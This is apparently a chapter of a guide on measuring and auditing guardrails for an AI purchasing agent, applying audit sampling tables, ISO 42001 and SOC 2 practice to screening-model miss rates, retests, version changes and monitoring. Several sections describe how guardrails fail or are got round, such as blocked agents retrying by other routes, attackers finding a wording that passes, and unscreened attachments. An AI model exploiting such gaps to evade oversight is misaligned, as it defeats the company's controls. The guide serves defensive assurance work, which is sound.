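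Even well-known public test sets are too small to verify strict limits on how often a model produces harmful output. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 requests would produce none 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The largest set in that review has 2,100 requests, and a test on it with no harmful output rules out only rates above 0.14%.

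### What the auditors' tables allow

Auditors of US federal agencies use sample sizes from the *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the Government Accountability Office publishes with a council of inspectors general. For controls that operate more often than weekly, the manual's main table uses 90% confidence and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. It lists a sample size of 45 with no deviations, which matches the formula's result.

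GAO generally accepts 90% confidence because auditors also learn about a control from other work, such as interviews and checks on the accounts. A company that has little evidence about its screening model besides the seeded test has more reason to use 95%.

A test that allows some failures needs more cases. To allow one failure, the tester adds the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

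(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 1 − C.

Each further failure adds another term. The table compares GAO's sample sizes with those in AICPA's *Proposed audit guide* (1982) and gives the results of the same calculation for a 1% limit.

| Failures allowed | 5% limit, 90% confidence (GAO) | 5% limit, 95% confidence (AICPA) | 1% limit, 95% confidence (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 | 299 |
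| 1 | 78 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 153 | 773 |
| 4 | 158 | 181 | 913 |

The sources sometimes differ by one item, but the difference isn't important. AICPA gives 77 items where GAO gives 78, and GAO's table for compliance tests gives 58 where the formula gives 59.

The smallest test takes the least work, but a good guardrail can easily fail it. Suppose a screening model misses only 0.2% of bad emails, well within a limit of 1%. It would pass the 299-case test, which allows no misses, only 55% of the time, but would pass the 913-case test, which allows four, about 96% of the time. A tester who expects an occasional miss should therefore choose a larger sample from the start.

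GAO's tables assume a population of more than 5,000 items, but the manual says a smaller population generally has little effect unless the sample exceeds 10% of it. Missing records matter more. If an auditor cannot examine a selected item in any suitable way, GAO treats it as a deviation, so a tester should count an order with no approval record as a failure rather than replace it with another order.

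### Adding cases after a failure

If a sample fails, GAO tells auditors not to add cases and then evaluate the larger sample with the same tables. Extending a sample is generally appropriate only if the auditor planned for it in advance, because each extension gives a bad control another chance to pass.

Extending a sample after a deviation gives a faulty control more chances to pass. Linford & Co, for example, starts with 25 items and extends to 40 and then 60 after deviations. A control that fails 8.8% of the time has a 10% chance of passing the first 25 items without a deviation. If passes after an extension also count, its chance of passing rises to about 17%, assuming that two deviations in the first 25 items count as a failure. The plan is not unreasonable, but the auditor should take into account that the extensions reduce the confidence a pass provides.

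AICPA's draft guide contains a plan that accounts for this. For a 5% limit and 90% confidence, the auditor first tests 50 items and accepts the control if there are no deviations. If there are one to three, the auditor keeps testing and accepts the control if the total is no more than one deviation at 101 items, two at 152 or three at 203. A fourth deviation at any point ends the test. The first stage requires 50 clean items instead of 45 to make up for the later chances to pass. A control with a true deviation rate of 5% would pass at one of these stages 9.8% of the time, within the permitted 10%.

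If the true rate is 0.5%, this plan needs 65 items on average, while a fixed sample that allows one deviation needs 77. A company testing a guardrail can also use this kind of plan, provided it writes down the steps before seeing any results.

### A clerk's error rate at an agent's speed

Auditors developed the usual tolerable rates of 5% and 10% for work done at human speed. A company that has 400 leavers a year and closes 5% of their accounts late has 20 late closures. If an agent sends 3,000 emails a day and 5% skip the screening model, it sends about 55,000 unscreened emails a year.

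The number of failures grows with the number of actions, even if the failure rate per action stays low. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the example of 1,000 unattended actions, each with a 0.5% chance of failure. On average, five will fail, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%.

It is therefore better to start from the harm the company can accept and work back to a miss rate. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's emails would reveal a supplier's confidential quote if nothing stopped it. At 3,000 emails a day, that is about 1,100 bad emails a year. A screening model with a 5% miss rate would let through about 55 of them. To let through only one a year, the company needs a miss rate of about 0.09%. To support that rate with 95% confidence, the model must catch every bad email in a test of about 3,300.

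The AICPA's 1982 tables stop at a tolerable rate of 2% and mark many of the larger samples as too costly for most audits. Running 3,300 emails through a screening model is much cheaper than checking 3,300 paper records, but writing 3,300 bad emails that differ in ways that matter is still expensive.

When failures are very rare, a tight estimate of their rate can require a prohibitive number of runs, as Kim, Gu and colleagues note in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Under the zero-failure rule, a tester would need 299,572 cases without a failure to support a claim of 99.999% reliability at 95% confidence. For limits this strict, a second guardrail or a cap on losses is usually more practical than a larger test.

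### Ten versions of one email

The zero-failure rule assumes that each case provides new information. Testers often break this assumption by writing a few bad emails and using an AI model to reword each one. If the screening model detects the trick in one version, it will probably detect it in the others, so the tenth version adds much less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-group correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if every case in a group always gets the same result. For groups of m cases, the number of independent cases that the test is worth is roughly

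n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a tester has 600 bad emails in 60 groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 600 emails provide about as much information as 162 independent ones. If the model catches all 600, the result rules out miss rates above 1.8%, so the company could not use it to support a 1% limit. Treating all 600 emails as independent would wrongly lower that bound to 0.5%.

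Adding more versions of the same emails doesn't solve the problem, because at this correlation 60 groups can never be worth more than 200 independent cases (60 / 0.3). Adding new groups helps much more. If the 600 emails came from 300 different ideas with two versions each, they would be worth about 460 independent cases, and a clean result would rule out rates above 0.65%.

The tester also needs an estimate of the correlation, which a clean run can't provide. An earlier test in which the model missed some cases might provide one. Without an estimate, the cautious choice is to count each group as a single case. A clean run on 60 groups then rules out miss rates above 4.9%.

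Repeated runs of the same email also form a group. Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company's engineering blog, distinguishes independent inputs from the correlated runs on each input. 100 runs of three emails still test only three emails, although the repeated runs help show whether the model changes its answer.

When a test finds some failures, the tester can use a bootstrap to calculate a range for the share of bad cases caught that allows for the grouping. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) did this for a guardrail tested with twelve basic attack framings and six variants of each. Each round of the bootstrap draws twelve framings at random from the original twelve, with repeats allowed, keeps all six variants of each together, and recalculates the share caught. After 4,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the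 range.

The bootstrap is misleading for a clean run because every redrawn sample also contains no misses, which makes the calculated range 0% to 0%. The tester should instead use the zero-failure rule with the reduced number of cases.

### A second try, and a hundredth

A miss rate usually describes one attempt, but an agent that the guardrail blocks may try again, and so may a fraudster. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

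1 − 0.98^k.

That is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred.

Attempts are rarely fully independent. If the screening model always gives the same answer to the same email, the 2% stays at 2% even when an attacker sends ten identical copies. But a persistent attacker will change the wording, and an agent looking for another way to finish its task does something similar. The tester can measure the effect of repeated attempts directly by allowing several per case and counting the cases in which any attempt gets through.

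Limiting attempts can be cheaper than using a better model. If the system stops the agent and calls a person after three blocked attempts, the chance that an attempt gets through before then is about 6%, even if the attempts are independent. Without a limit, a company that wants to keep that chance below 5% over a hundred independent attempts needs a miss rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and about 5,800 test cases without a miss to support that figure.

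Repetition also matters when the guardrail has to get every ordinary case right, because single-try results can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of questions that people find easy, has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family.

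These five models had the necessary ability, because they solved every family when one success in several attempts was enough. Across all 18 models, the gap between this lenient measure and the strict one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the confidence intervals were calculated by resampling whole families, which accounts for the similarity of the variants.

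The percentages will not transfer directly to a screening model. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. All the tasks were single questions, not long jobs with tools. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found that the gap between single-try success and consistent success grows as an agent's tasks get longer, so a short test may understate the problem for agents.

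The gap also appears in text-only work. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the pass rate for individual runs on programming tasks overstated the share of tasks a model could handle without retries by up to 17.8 percentage points. The gap was largest for mid-performing models. A company should be especially careful with a screening model that gets most cases right but is often inconsistent on difficult ones.

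Developers' reports can be hard to compare for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic result counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and a Google report allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly in the zero-failure rule. A vendor that reports "0% missed" should also state how many different cases it used, how many attempts it made at each, and whether the 0% is exact or rounded.

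### Why ordinary traffic is the wrong place to look for misses

Reading random emails rarely turns up a miss, and under the zero-failure rule, finding none proves little. For example, reading 3,000 random emails from the purchasing agent without finding a miss may prove less about a 0.1% limit than it seems to.

For a miss rate, only the bad emails count towards the sample size. If one email in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three. Even if the model blocked all three, the result would rule out only miss rates above 63%. To rule out miss rates above 5%, the tester would need 59 bad emails, all of them blocked, and would have to read about 59,000 emails to find them.

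Random traffic is still the right source of cases for measuring the false-alarm rate, since nearly all of it is acceptable. A test therefore needs separate sample sizes for bad and acceptable cases. A single total, such as "3,059 emails tested", doesn't show which of the two is small.

Past approvals can also make an agent look more reliable than it would be without review. Suppose a manager reviews every order the agent drafts, and the company wants to drop the review after 299 orders without a problem. If the manager had been sending back bad drafts, and the company counted only the orders that went through, the clean record would reflect the manager's corrections. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* says of its own approval rule that the count bounds the failure rate with a reviewer present, while the company needs the rate without one. The company should count problems in the agent's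 original drafts, including those the manager sent back.

### What no sample size covers

All these formulas account only for chance in which cases are drawn. They assume that the test cases come from the same mix as the cases the guardrail will face, but evaluation cases often do not resemble real work. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting this mismatch. If all 2,995 bad emails state a supplier's price in the text, catching every one does not show that the guardrail would catch an email with the price in an attached spreadsheet.

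Failures also tend to cluster. In a summary of their work, Kim, Gu and colleagues report that several capable models failed systematically on some families of school mathematics problems. By concentrating on the versions where failures were likely, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling. A tester can likewise add more cases in the areas where earlier misses occurred, but then has to weight the results to estimate the overall miss rate, because the raw share of misses will be too high.

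An attacker can also look for those clusters. Suppose a screening model misses 1% of all the ways to word a fraudulent request. A random request has a 1% chance of getting through, but a fraudster who finds one wording that works can send it to every company that uses the model. The miss rate for that fraudster's requests may be close to 100%, even though the 299 test cases without a miss behind the company's 1% claim are genuine.

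A company should therefore state which kinds of bad case its bound covers, and have skilled people spend some of the testing time attacking the guardrail however they like. If they get through, the company has found a weakness to fix and a new group of cases for its next test. The company cannot calculate a failure rate from unsuccessful attacks, because they are not a random sample.

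## Keeping the evidence valid when the agent changes

A test result describes the agent and guardrails that the company tested, and the company may change either the next day. Suppose the purchasing agent's screening model blocked all 299 bad emails in a March test. In April, an engineer adds a line to the screening model's instructions that lets the agent discuss prices with "partners". Suppliers could count as partners, so the model may now pass emails that it used to block. The March result still holds, but only for a version the company no longer uses.

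### The configuration record

A result therefore needs a record of the exact setup that produced it.

| Part | What to record | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The provider and exact version of the agent's model and the screening model | The provider replaces the screening model |
| Instructions | The full text that each model receives | An engineer adds the line about partners |
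| Tools | Every tool the agent can use | The agent gains a chat tool that bypasses the email screen |
| Permissions | An export of what the agent's credentials allow | Someone lets the agent edit supplier records |
| Guardrail settings | Thresholds, block lists, exceptions and approvers | The approval limit rises from 5,000 to 10,000 euros |
| Data sources | The mailboxes, databases and documents the agent reads | The company connects an inbox that strangers can write to |

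The company can give each combination a number, such as PA-14, and put that number on the test report and in every log entry. An auditor can then pick any email from the log and find the test that covers it. The record should also include a hash of the instructions to prove that nobody edited them afterwards. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a different code.

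ISO 42001 supports this practice but doesn't prescribe a format. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, clause 7.5.3 requires the company to control changes to documents and gives version control as an example. Controls A.4.3 to A.4.5 require the company to document the AI system's data, tools and computing resources. Clause 8.1 requires it to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment when "significant changes" are proposed or occur, and the company has to decide which changes are significant.

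The record can no longer always include temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses words. Testers have relied on low values to make repeated tests more consistent. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings removed from the October 2026 version of its programming interface (API), and Google deprecated it in July. Testers who use these models have to repeat their tests and measure how much the results vary instead.

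### How auditors carry a result forward

Auditors of ordinary software do not repeat every test every year. They use a method called benchmarking, which has nothing to do with the benchmarks that rank AI models. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, an auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline. The auditor can later conclude that the control still works without repeating the test, on two conditions:

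- The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.
- The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

AS 2201 sets no fixed lifetime for a baseline. Toshkoff and Sacramone say three years is generally appropriate, with a new baseline after significant configuration changes. They warn that companies typically can't use the method in some high-risk areas, such as revenue.

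The 5,000-euro approval rule suits benchmarking because its limit is a single setting and the purchasing system can log every change to it. The tester also has to check any data the rule depends on. If the agent places orders in dollars, an outdated exchange rate could let orders above 5,000 euros through without approval, even though nobody had changed the rule.

A screening model on a supplier's servers is a much weaker candidate. The company can control its own instructions and thresholds, but not the supplier's program changes. AS 2201 suggests using a report of program compilation dates as evidence that the programs have not changed, but a customer of a hosted model usually has only a version name and the supplier's assurance.

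According to AS 2201, benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when the vendor does not let customers modify the code. That makes sense for software on the company's own machines, which stays the same until the company installs an update. But the supplier of a hosted model can make changes that the customer cannot see. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers avoids this problem, because it can check the model file's hash at any time.

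Even an unchanged control can stop working if its inputs change. AS 2201 gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts, which fails once negative amounts appear. Similarly, a screening model tested on English emails may perform worse once the company takes on suppliers who write in Polish.

A company can reasonably benchmark its fixed rules and permission limits. It can also keep using a hosted screening model's measured miss rate for weeks or months, as long as the version name stays the same and regular checks show no shift. Human approval is not automated, so benchmarking does not apply to it.

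### What model providers promise

How long a company can rely on a version name depends on the provider. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* and deprecations page, AWS's *Model lifecycle* for Amazon Bedrock, and the 2026 policies of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

| Provider | Does a named version stay the same? | Minimum notice of retirement | What happens at retirement |
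|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model does, but the systems around it can change | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | Its retirement policy does not cover this | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail or go to a newer model |
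| Microsoft Foundry | Yes, once the model is generally available | 60 days, or 30 for previews | Standard deployments upgrade automatically unless the customer opts out |
| Amazon Bedrock | Its lifecycle policy does not cover this | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail |

The Bedrock terms apply to models launched since 7 September 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives at least six months' notice for older ones.

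A provider may answer a request for a specific model version with a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks, and Google's public changelog contains no earlier warning. A company whose screening model ran on 3.7 would have had a different guardrail that day without changing anything. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* shows that Google announced automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, seven weeks after its release. A company should therefore log both the model name it requested and, if the provider supplies one, the model name returned with each reply.

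Names such as "gemini-flash-latest" are worse for evidence because the model behind them is meant to change. Google pointed that name at a new model in January 2026 and again in May. Anthropic keeps the model behind each version name fixed, but says that updates to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

When a model retires, a failed request shows the change more clearly than a silent replacement does. In March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. Customers can opt out of such upgrades, but then the deployment stops working when the model retires. For a guardrail, opting out is safer only if the company's system holds actions that it cannot screen. If the system lets them through, every email will go out unscreened from the retirement date.

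Providers can also give less notice than usual. OpenAI, for example, makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns. It also announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead, although its general minimum is six. A company should know in advance how long a full retest takes, because 60 days may not be enough to write new cases, test a replacement and fix any problems found. Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after launch, so a company with a three-year ISO certificate will have to replace its model at least once in that time.

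When a vendor retires a tool, the test evidence stored in it can be lost. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tool and its store of reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. A company that had recorded only a prompt's reference number could lose the text it had tested. Companies should keep their own copies of instructions, test cases and results.

### What a supplier's audit report leaves out

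Suppose the company buys its email screening from a vendor whose product runs on another company's model. Clause 8.1 of ISO 42001 makes the buyer responsible for controlling external services. Control A.10.3 also requires the buyer to have a process for ensuring that what suppliers provide fits its own approach to responsible AI.

The vendor may offer a SOC 2 report as evidence. Under what accountants call the carve-out method, the report can exclude the controls of a subcontractor, in this case the model provider. It then describes what the subcontractor does and which controls the vendor expects it to have. It may also list controls that the customer must run, such as limiting who can change the blocking threshold. A clean report therefore does not show that anyone tested the model provider's controls or that the customer runs its own.

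The buyer should assign each control on both lists to somebody. It can ask for the model provider's own report on the excluded controls, and it needs the same evidence for its own controls as for any other. AS 2201 has a similar requirement for financial audits. If a supplier's controls achieve their objectives only when the customer applies certain procedures, the auditor has to evaluate whether the customer is applying them.

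If the vendor's report covers January to June and the buyer's own period ends in December, the report leaves a six-month gap. Under AS 2201, the auditor would ask managers about later changes, including new contract terms, errors in the service and changes in the data it returns. The longer the gap and the more important the service, the more additional evidence the auditor needs.

The buyer can also test the service directly. AS 2201 lets auditors rely on a customer's own checks, such as independently repeating some of the supplier's work. For email screening, the buyer would send the vendor's service a set of the buyer's own test emails that it should catch, and measure the miss rate. Such a test is often the only evidence that covers the whole chain, including the excluded subcontractor.

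### Which changes call for a retest

A full retest after every edit would be expensive, and engineers would soon look for ways to avoid it. For smaller changes, a company can rerun a short collection of cases, called a regression set, to check whether anything has broken. Neither ISO 42001 nor AS 2201 specifies which changes to an AI agent need which test, so the company has to write its own policy. The following is a reasonable starting point.

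| Change | Retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the screening model | Full | Any of its judgements may differ |
| New version of the agent's model | Full for the screening model; a settings check for fixed rules and permission limits | The agent may write differently and try other routes |
| New tool, or a data source that outsiders can write to | Full, for the harms it makes possible | The old cases did not cover them |
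| Wider permissions | Full permission test | A new permission may be harmful in combination with an old one |
| New exception in the screening instructions | Full for the kinds of case it affects, regression set for the rest | The exception may cover more than its author intended |
| Small rewording of the instructions | Regression set, then a full retest if results shift | Models can react to minor changes in wording |
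| Possible change to a supplier's infrastructure | Regression set | Behaviour may differ under the same version name |
| New layout for approval requests | Planted requests | Approvers may overlook information that has moved |
| New spending limit | One order on each side of the limit, for each path | Ordinary software treats similar orders alike |
| New blocking threshold, same model | None, if the company kept the model's scores | It can recalculate both error rates from the scores |
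| New dashboard that only reads the logs | None | It cannot affect what the agent does |

If the company tries several thresholds and picks the one that looks best, it should test it on new cases, because the threshold's good results on the old ones may be due to luck.

A regression set can detect a broken guardrail but not a slightly worse one. Suppose it contains 60 independent bad cases. If the miss rate has jumped from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one miss is 99.8%. If the rate has only doubled to 2%, the chance of at least one miss is 70%, but an unchanged guardrail with a 1% miss rate would also produce one 45% of the time. Ten small edits could each pass and still add up to a serious decline. The company should therefore run a full retest at fixed intervals, even if no single change required one.

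### Three changes in six months

Changes partway through a period make it harder to support a SOC 2 Type 2 report, or any similar claim that a guardrail worked throughout. Suppose the claim covers January to June, the agent sends 3,000 emails a day, and the company changes the screening model's setup three times. The company tests only the first and last versions, with 299 bad emails each, and the model blocks them all.

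| Configuration | In use | Emails sent | Highest miss rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | 1 January to 9 February | 120,000 | 1.0% |
| B: new model version | 10 February to 31 March | 150,000 | No test |
| C: B with an exception for "partners" | 1 to 12 April | 36,000 | No test |
| D: C with a narrower exception | 13 April to 30 June | 237,000 | 1.0% |

Each of the four configurations is a separate population. If one email in 1,000 is bad, configuration C received about 36 bad emails. If its loose exception let half of those through, the company leaked about 18 quotes in twelve days, and neither test would have revealed the leaks.

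If the company splits the 300 cases evenly between the four configurations and finds no misses, it can rule out only miss rates above 3.9% for each one. Pooling the results gives a bound of 1%, but only on the average miss rate, so one configuration could still exceed it. To support a 1% limit for each configuration, the company needs 299 clean cases on each. It can reuse the same 299 cases, as long as nobody has tuned the model to them.

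If the company kept the instructions and settings for the old configurations B and C, it can still run the bad emails through them in July, but only if the supplier still offers the model. AWS says Bedrock customers may lose access to a model in its notice period if they go 15 days without using it. Testing each configuration before it goes live is safer.

The other guardrails may need less work. None of the three changes affected the 5,000-euro rule, so its orders still form a single population. One query can also check that every email had a screening record, however many configurations there were, as long as each log entry includes the configuration number. A company needs the configuration number when it tries a new version on a tenth of its traffic, because two configurations then run on the same day.

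A company can limit the number of populations by grouping routine changes into one release a month, but it should not delay an urgent fix to avoid creating another population. If an exception is leaking quotes, the company should correct it at once, test the new version as soon as possible and record the gap.

### Evidence between tests

Continuous monitoring covers some of the time between full tests. In the system that Lupo and colleagues propose, when a control fails a check, the failure counts against the specific claim that depends on that control. They demonstrated the system by mapping the Australian government's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Such a system is only as reliable as its individual checks, and each of the common checks can give misleading results.

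Scheduled seeded tests are the most direct method. The company might plant ten bad emails a day in the live system, with a separate block further along so that none can reach a supplier. If the miss rate jumped to 20%, the chance of at least one miss on the first day would be 89%. A rise from 1% to 2% is much harder to notice. It would increase the expected misses in a month from three to six, but even at 1%, six or more would occur in about one month in twelve. The planted emails have to look like ordinary ones. If they all come from the same test account, the model may respond to the account rather than the content.

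Block rates are easy to track but ambiguous. If b is the share of emails that are bad, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

block rate = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f.

Suppose 1% of an agent's emails are bad, and the filter misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the good ones. It then blocks about 1.35% of all emails. If that falls to 1.0%, the agent may be writing fewer bad emails (0.63%), or the filter may be wrongly blocking fewer good ones (0.05%) or missing more bad ones (40%). Seeded tests would reveal the higher miss rate, and reading a sample of blocked emails would reveal a change in false alarms. The block rate can also stay steady while the agent writes more bad emails and the filter misses more of them.

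Alerts should notify the company when a guardrail stops running. Many rely on a status signal, which can stay green while emails bypass the screening model. Comparing the hourly counts of emails sent and screening records works better. At 3,000 emails a day, a six-hour gap in screening means about 750 unscreened emails. The alert can fail too, so the company should occasionally switch off the guardrail in a test copy of the system and time how long somebody takes to respond.

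Logs need protection because the people and agents they describe may be able to edit them. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone could still rebuild the whole chain or delete the newest entries, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that the agent and its administrators cannot write to. This makes later changes detectable, but it does not help if the software recorded an event incorrectly or never recorded it.

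Finally, the company should keep some test cases hidden from the developers, who might otherwise tune the guardrail to those cases, even unintentionally. Once a tester shows the developers a case that the guardrail missed so that they can fix the problem, that case is no longer a fair test and needs to be replaced.

Repeated attempts can produce a misleading pass even when the test cases stay secret. Suppose the developers submit ten versions of a screening model, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and the tester runs each one on 299 new cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a miss, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 40%. The tester should keep a record of every attempt, including the failures, and an auditor who receives a clean result should ask how many attempts came before it.

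## From test results to findings, reports and certificates

Suppose a tester sends 300 emails through the purchasing agent's screening model, each revealing a supplier's quote to a competitor, and nine get past it. That is a 3% miss rate, and the company's limit is 1%, so this looks like a failure. The reason those nine got through determines what the company should fix and what an auditor will write.

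### Confirming the failure

An apparent miss can result from a mistake in the test. The tester should check that the email was bad, that it reached the guardrail and that the grader recorded the response correctly. Here the nine emails have different explanations.

| What happened | Emails | Kind of failure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier publishes the price on its website | 1 | None, because the label was wrong | Remove the email from the test set |
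| The screening model answered too late, and the mail system had already released the email | 2 | Deviation | Hold every email until the model answers |
| The price was in an attached spreadsheet, which the model never received | 6 | Miss | Give the model the contents of attachments |

That leaves six misses among the 297 bad emails that the model checked, or 2.0%. Even this figure is misleading, because the test set contained only six emails with the price in a spreadsheet, and the model missed all of them. If half of real leaks involve spreadsheets, the miss rate in daily use could be around 50%.

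Developers have a reason to dispute misses but not catches, so someone outside the development team should recheck the labels, ideally on a mix of missed and caught emails without knowing which are which. A miss still counts if the model blocks the email on a second try, because in daily use the model has only one chance to block each email.

### Design or operation?

The PCAOB's AS 2201 defines two kinds of deficiency. A deficiency in design exists if a necessary control is missing, or if an existing control would not meet its objective even if it operated as designed. A deficiency in operation exists if a properly designed control does not operate as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence.

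The distinction matters because reminding staff to follow a procedure won't fix a gap in it, and rewriting a sound procedure won't help if a manager ignores it.

The spreadsheet emails show a deficiency in design, because the screening model checked everything the company had arranged for it to receive. The late answers are harder to classify. Both emails skipped the check, which looks like a failure of operation, but the deficiency is in design if an engineer had set the mail system to release any email after ten seconds without an answer. It is in operation if the system was set to hold such emails and somebody switched that setting off for a busy weekend.

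The definitions fit less well when a screening model reads a bad email but misjudges it. If a clerk did this for lack of competence, an auditor would record a deficiency in operation. For a model, it makes more sense to treat an excessive miss rate as a deficiency in design, because the company chose how capable a model to use when it built the guardrail. An exception is a model that passed its test and then got worse after the provider changed something. Auditors could reasonably disagree about which label to use, but the company should apply its choice consistently.

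### Correcting the failure and its cause

ISO 42001 defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. A single missed email is not automatically a nonconformity, because the standard does not require guardrails to catch everything. Exceeding the company's own 1% limit is one if the company adopted that limit as a requirement.

Clause 10.2 of the standard (Bureau of Indian Standards text) then requires the company to control and correct the problem and deal with the consequences. Here the company could stop the agent from sending attachments to suppliers and have somebody read the spreadsheets the agent has already sent. If two of them contained a competitor's prices, the company also has to deal with those leaks.

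Next, the company has to evaluate whether it needs to eliminate the cause, by reviewing the nonconformity, determining why it happened and looking for similar ones. Suppose the agent gained the ability to send attachments after an engineer connected the screening model, and nobody reran the screening test. The missing spreadsheet text is then only the immediate cause, and the company also has to fix the way it approves new tools. PDFs, images and links to shared folders may have the same gap, and so may the company's other agents.

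Finally, the company must implement the action needed, review whether it worked and change the management system if necessary. It must also keep records of the nonconformity, the actions and their results. Rerunning the six missed emails is a weak test of the correction, because the developers have already seen them. The company needs new emails with attachments. If the guardrail misses none of 59, the company can rule out a miss rate above 5% for that kind of email at 95% confidence. It should also test harmless attachments, since a model that blocks every spreadsheet would pass the first test.

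Corrective actions must be "appropriate to the effects" of the nonconformity, so one late approval with no consequences does not require all this work.

A company could also respond by raising its limit to 3%. ISO 42001 lets it set its own risk criteria, and the original limit may have been too strict. But an auditor should compare the date of the change with the date of the test and look for a reason for it other than the result. The designated managers also have to accept the higher remaining risk.

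### Other controls that covered the risk

A deficiency is less serious if another control would have stopped the harm. Auditors call that other control a compensating control. Under AS 2201, it reduces the deficiency's severity only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that matters.

Suppose the mail system also blocks attachments that contain the word "confidential". The company should run the six missed emails through this filter. If the filter stops only one, it compensates for very little. A monthly review of sent emails might find all six, but only after a competitor has seen the prices. Even a good compensating control does not remove the deficiency. The company also now depends on a control it may never have tested.

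Deficiencies can also make each other worse. AS 2201 says that several deficiencies affecting the same account can together amount to a material weakness, the most serious category, even if each is minor alone. The purchasing agent's spreadsheet gap is more serious if an overly broad permission also lets the agent email anyone outside the company.

### ISO grades and SOC 2 opinions

The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, classes a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities on the same issue can add up to a major one if they reveal a systemic failure. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected each major nonconformity and acted on its cause. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the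 company's plan. Auditors can also record an opportunity for improvement, but they may not use that label for a nonconformity.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report lists each exception next to the test that revealed it. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which takes one of four forms:

- An unqualified opinion means that the system description is fair and that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively, in all material respects.
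- A qualified opinion means the same except for a stated problem, which is material but limited in extent.
- An adverse opinion means that the problems are both material and pervasive.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not obtain enough evidence to give an opinion.

The auditor's opinion concerns the criteria and the company's commitments, not each control separately. A failed guardrail can therefore appear in a report with an unqualified opinion if other controls met the same criterion. Managers often add a written response to an exception, but the auditor normally gives no opinion on that response.

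Repairing a control partway through the period helps less in a Type 2 report than in an audit of controls over financial reporting. Under AS 2201, the auditor gives an opinion on the company's controls as of a single date, so the auditor can generally ignore a faulty control if the company replaced it early enough for the new one to be tested. A Type 2 opinion covers the whole period, including the months before the repair.

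The table gives plausible outcomes for guardrails. Neither system has an official list, and much depends on the auditor's judgement.

| What the auditor finds | ISO 42001 audit | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| The model exceeded its miss limit, and the company noticed, fixed it and retested | Probably no new nonconformity | An exception for part of the period, if the limit is part of the control |
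| Two of 40 sampled payments lack a recorded phone call | Probably minor | Two listed exceptions, possibly with an unqualified opinion |
| The company skipped two of its four planned guardrail tests | Minor, or major if other monitoring also lapsed | An exception, if the company lists the quarterly test as a control |
| The company has never measured whether any guardrail works | Probably major | Possibly no exception, if the listed control is only that a model screens every email, although the auditor should question its design |

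### Can a company conform with a guardrail that misses many cases?

Suppose a screening model misses 30% of rude emails, but the company measured this properly, its criteria allow up to 40%, and the designated managers accepted the remaining risk. An auditor would have no obvious reason to record a nonconformity. Even if the limit were 20%, the company could still conform if it recorded the failure and acted on it.

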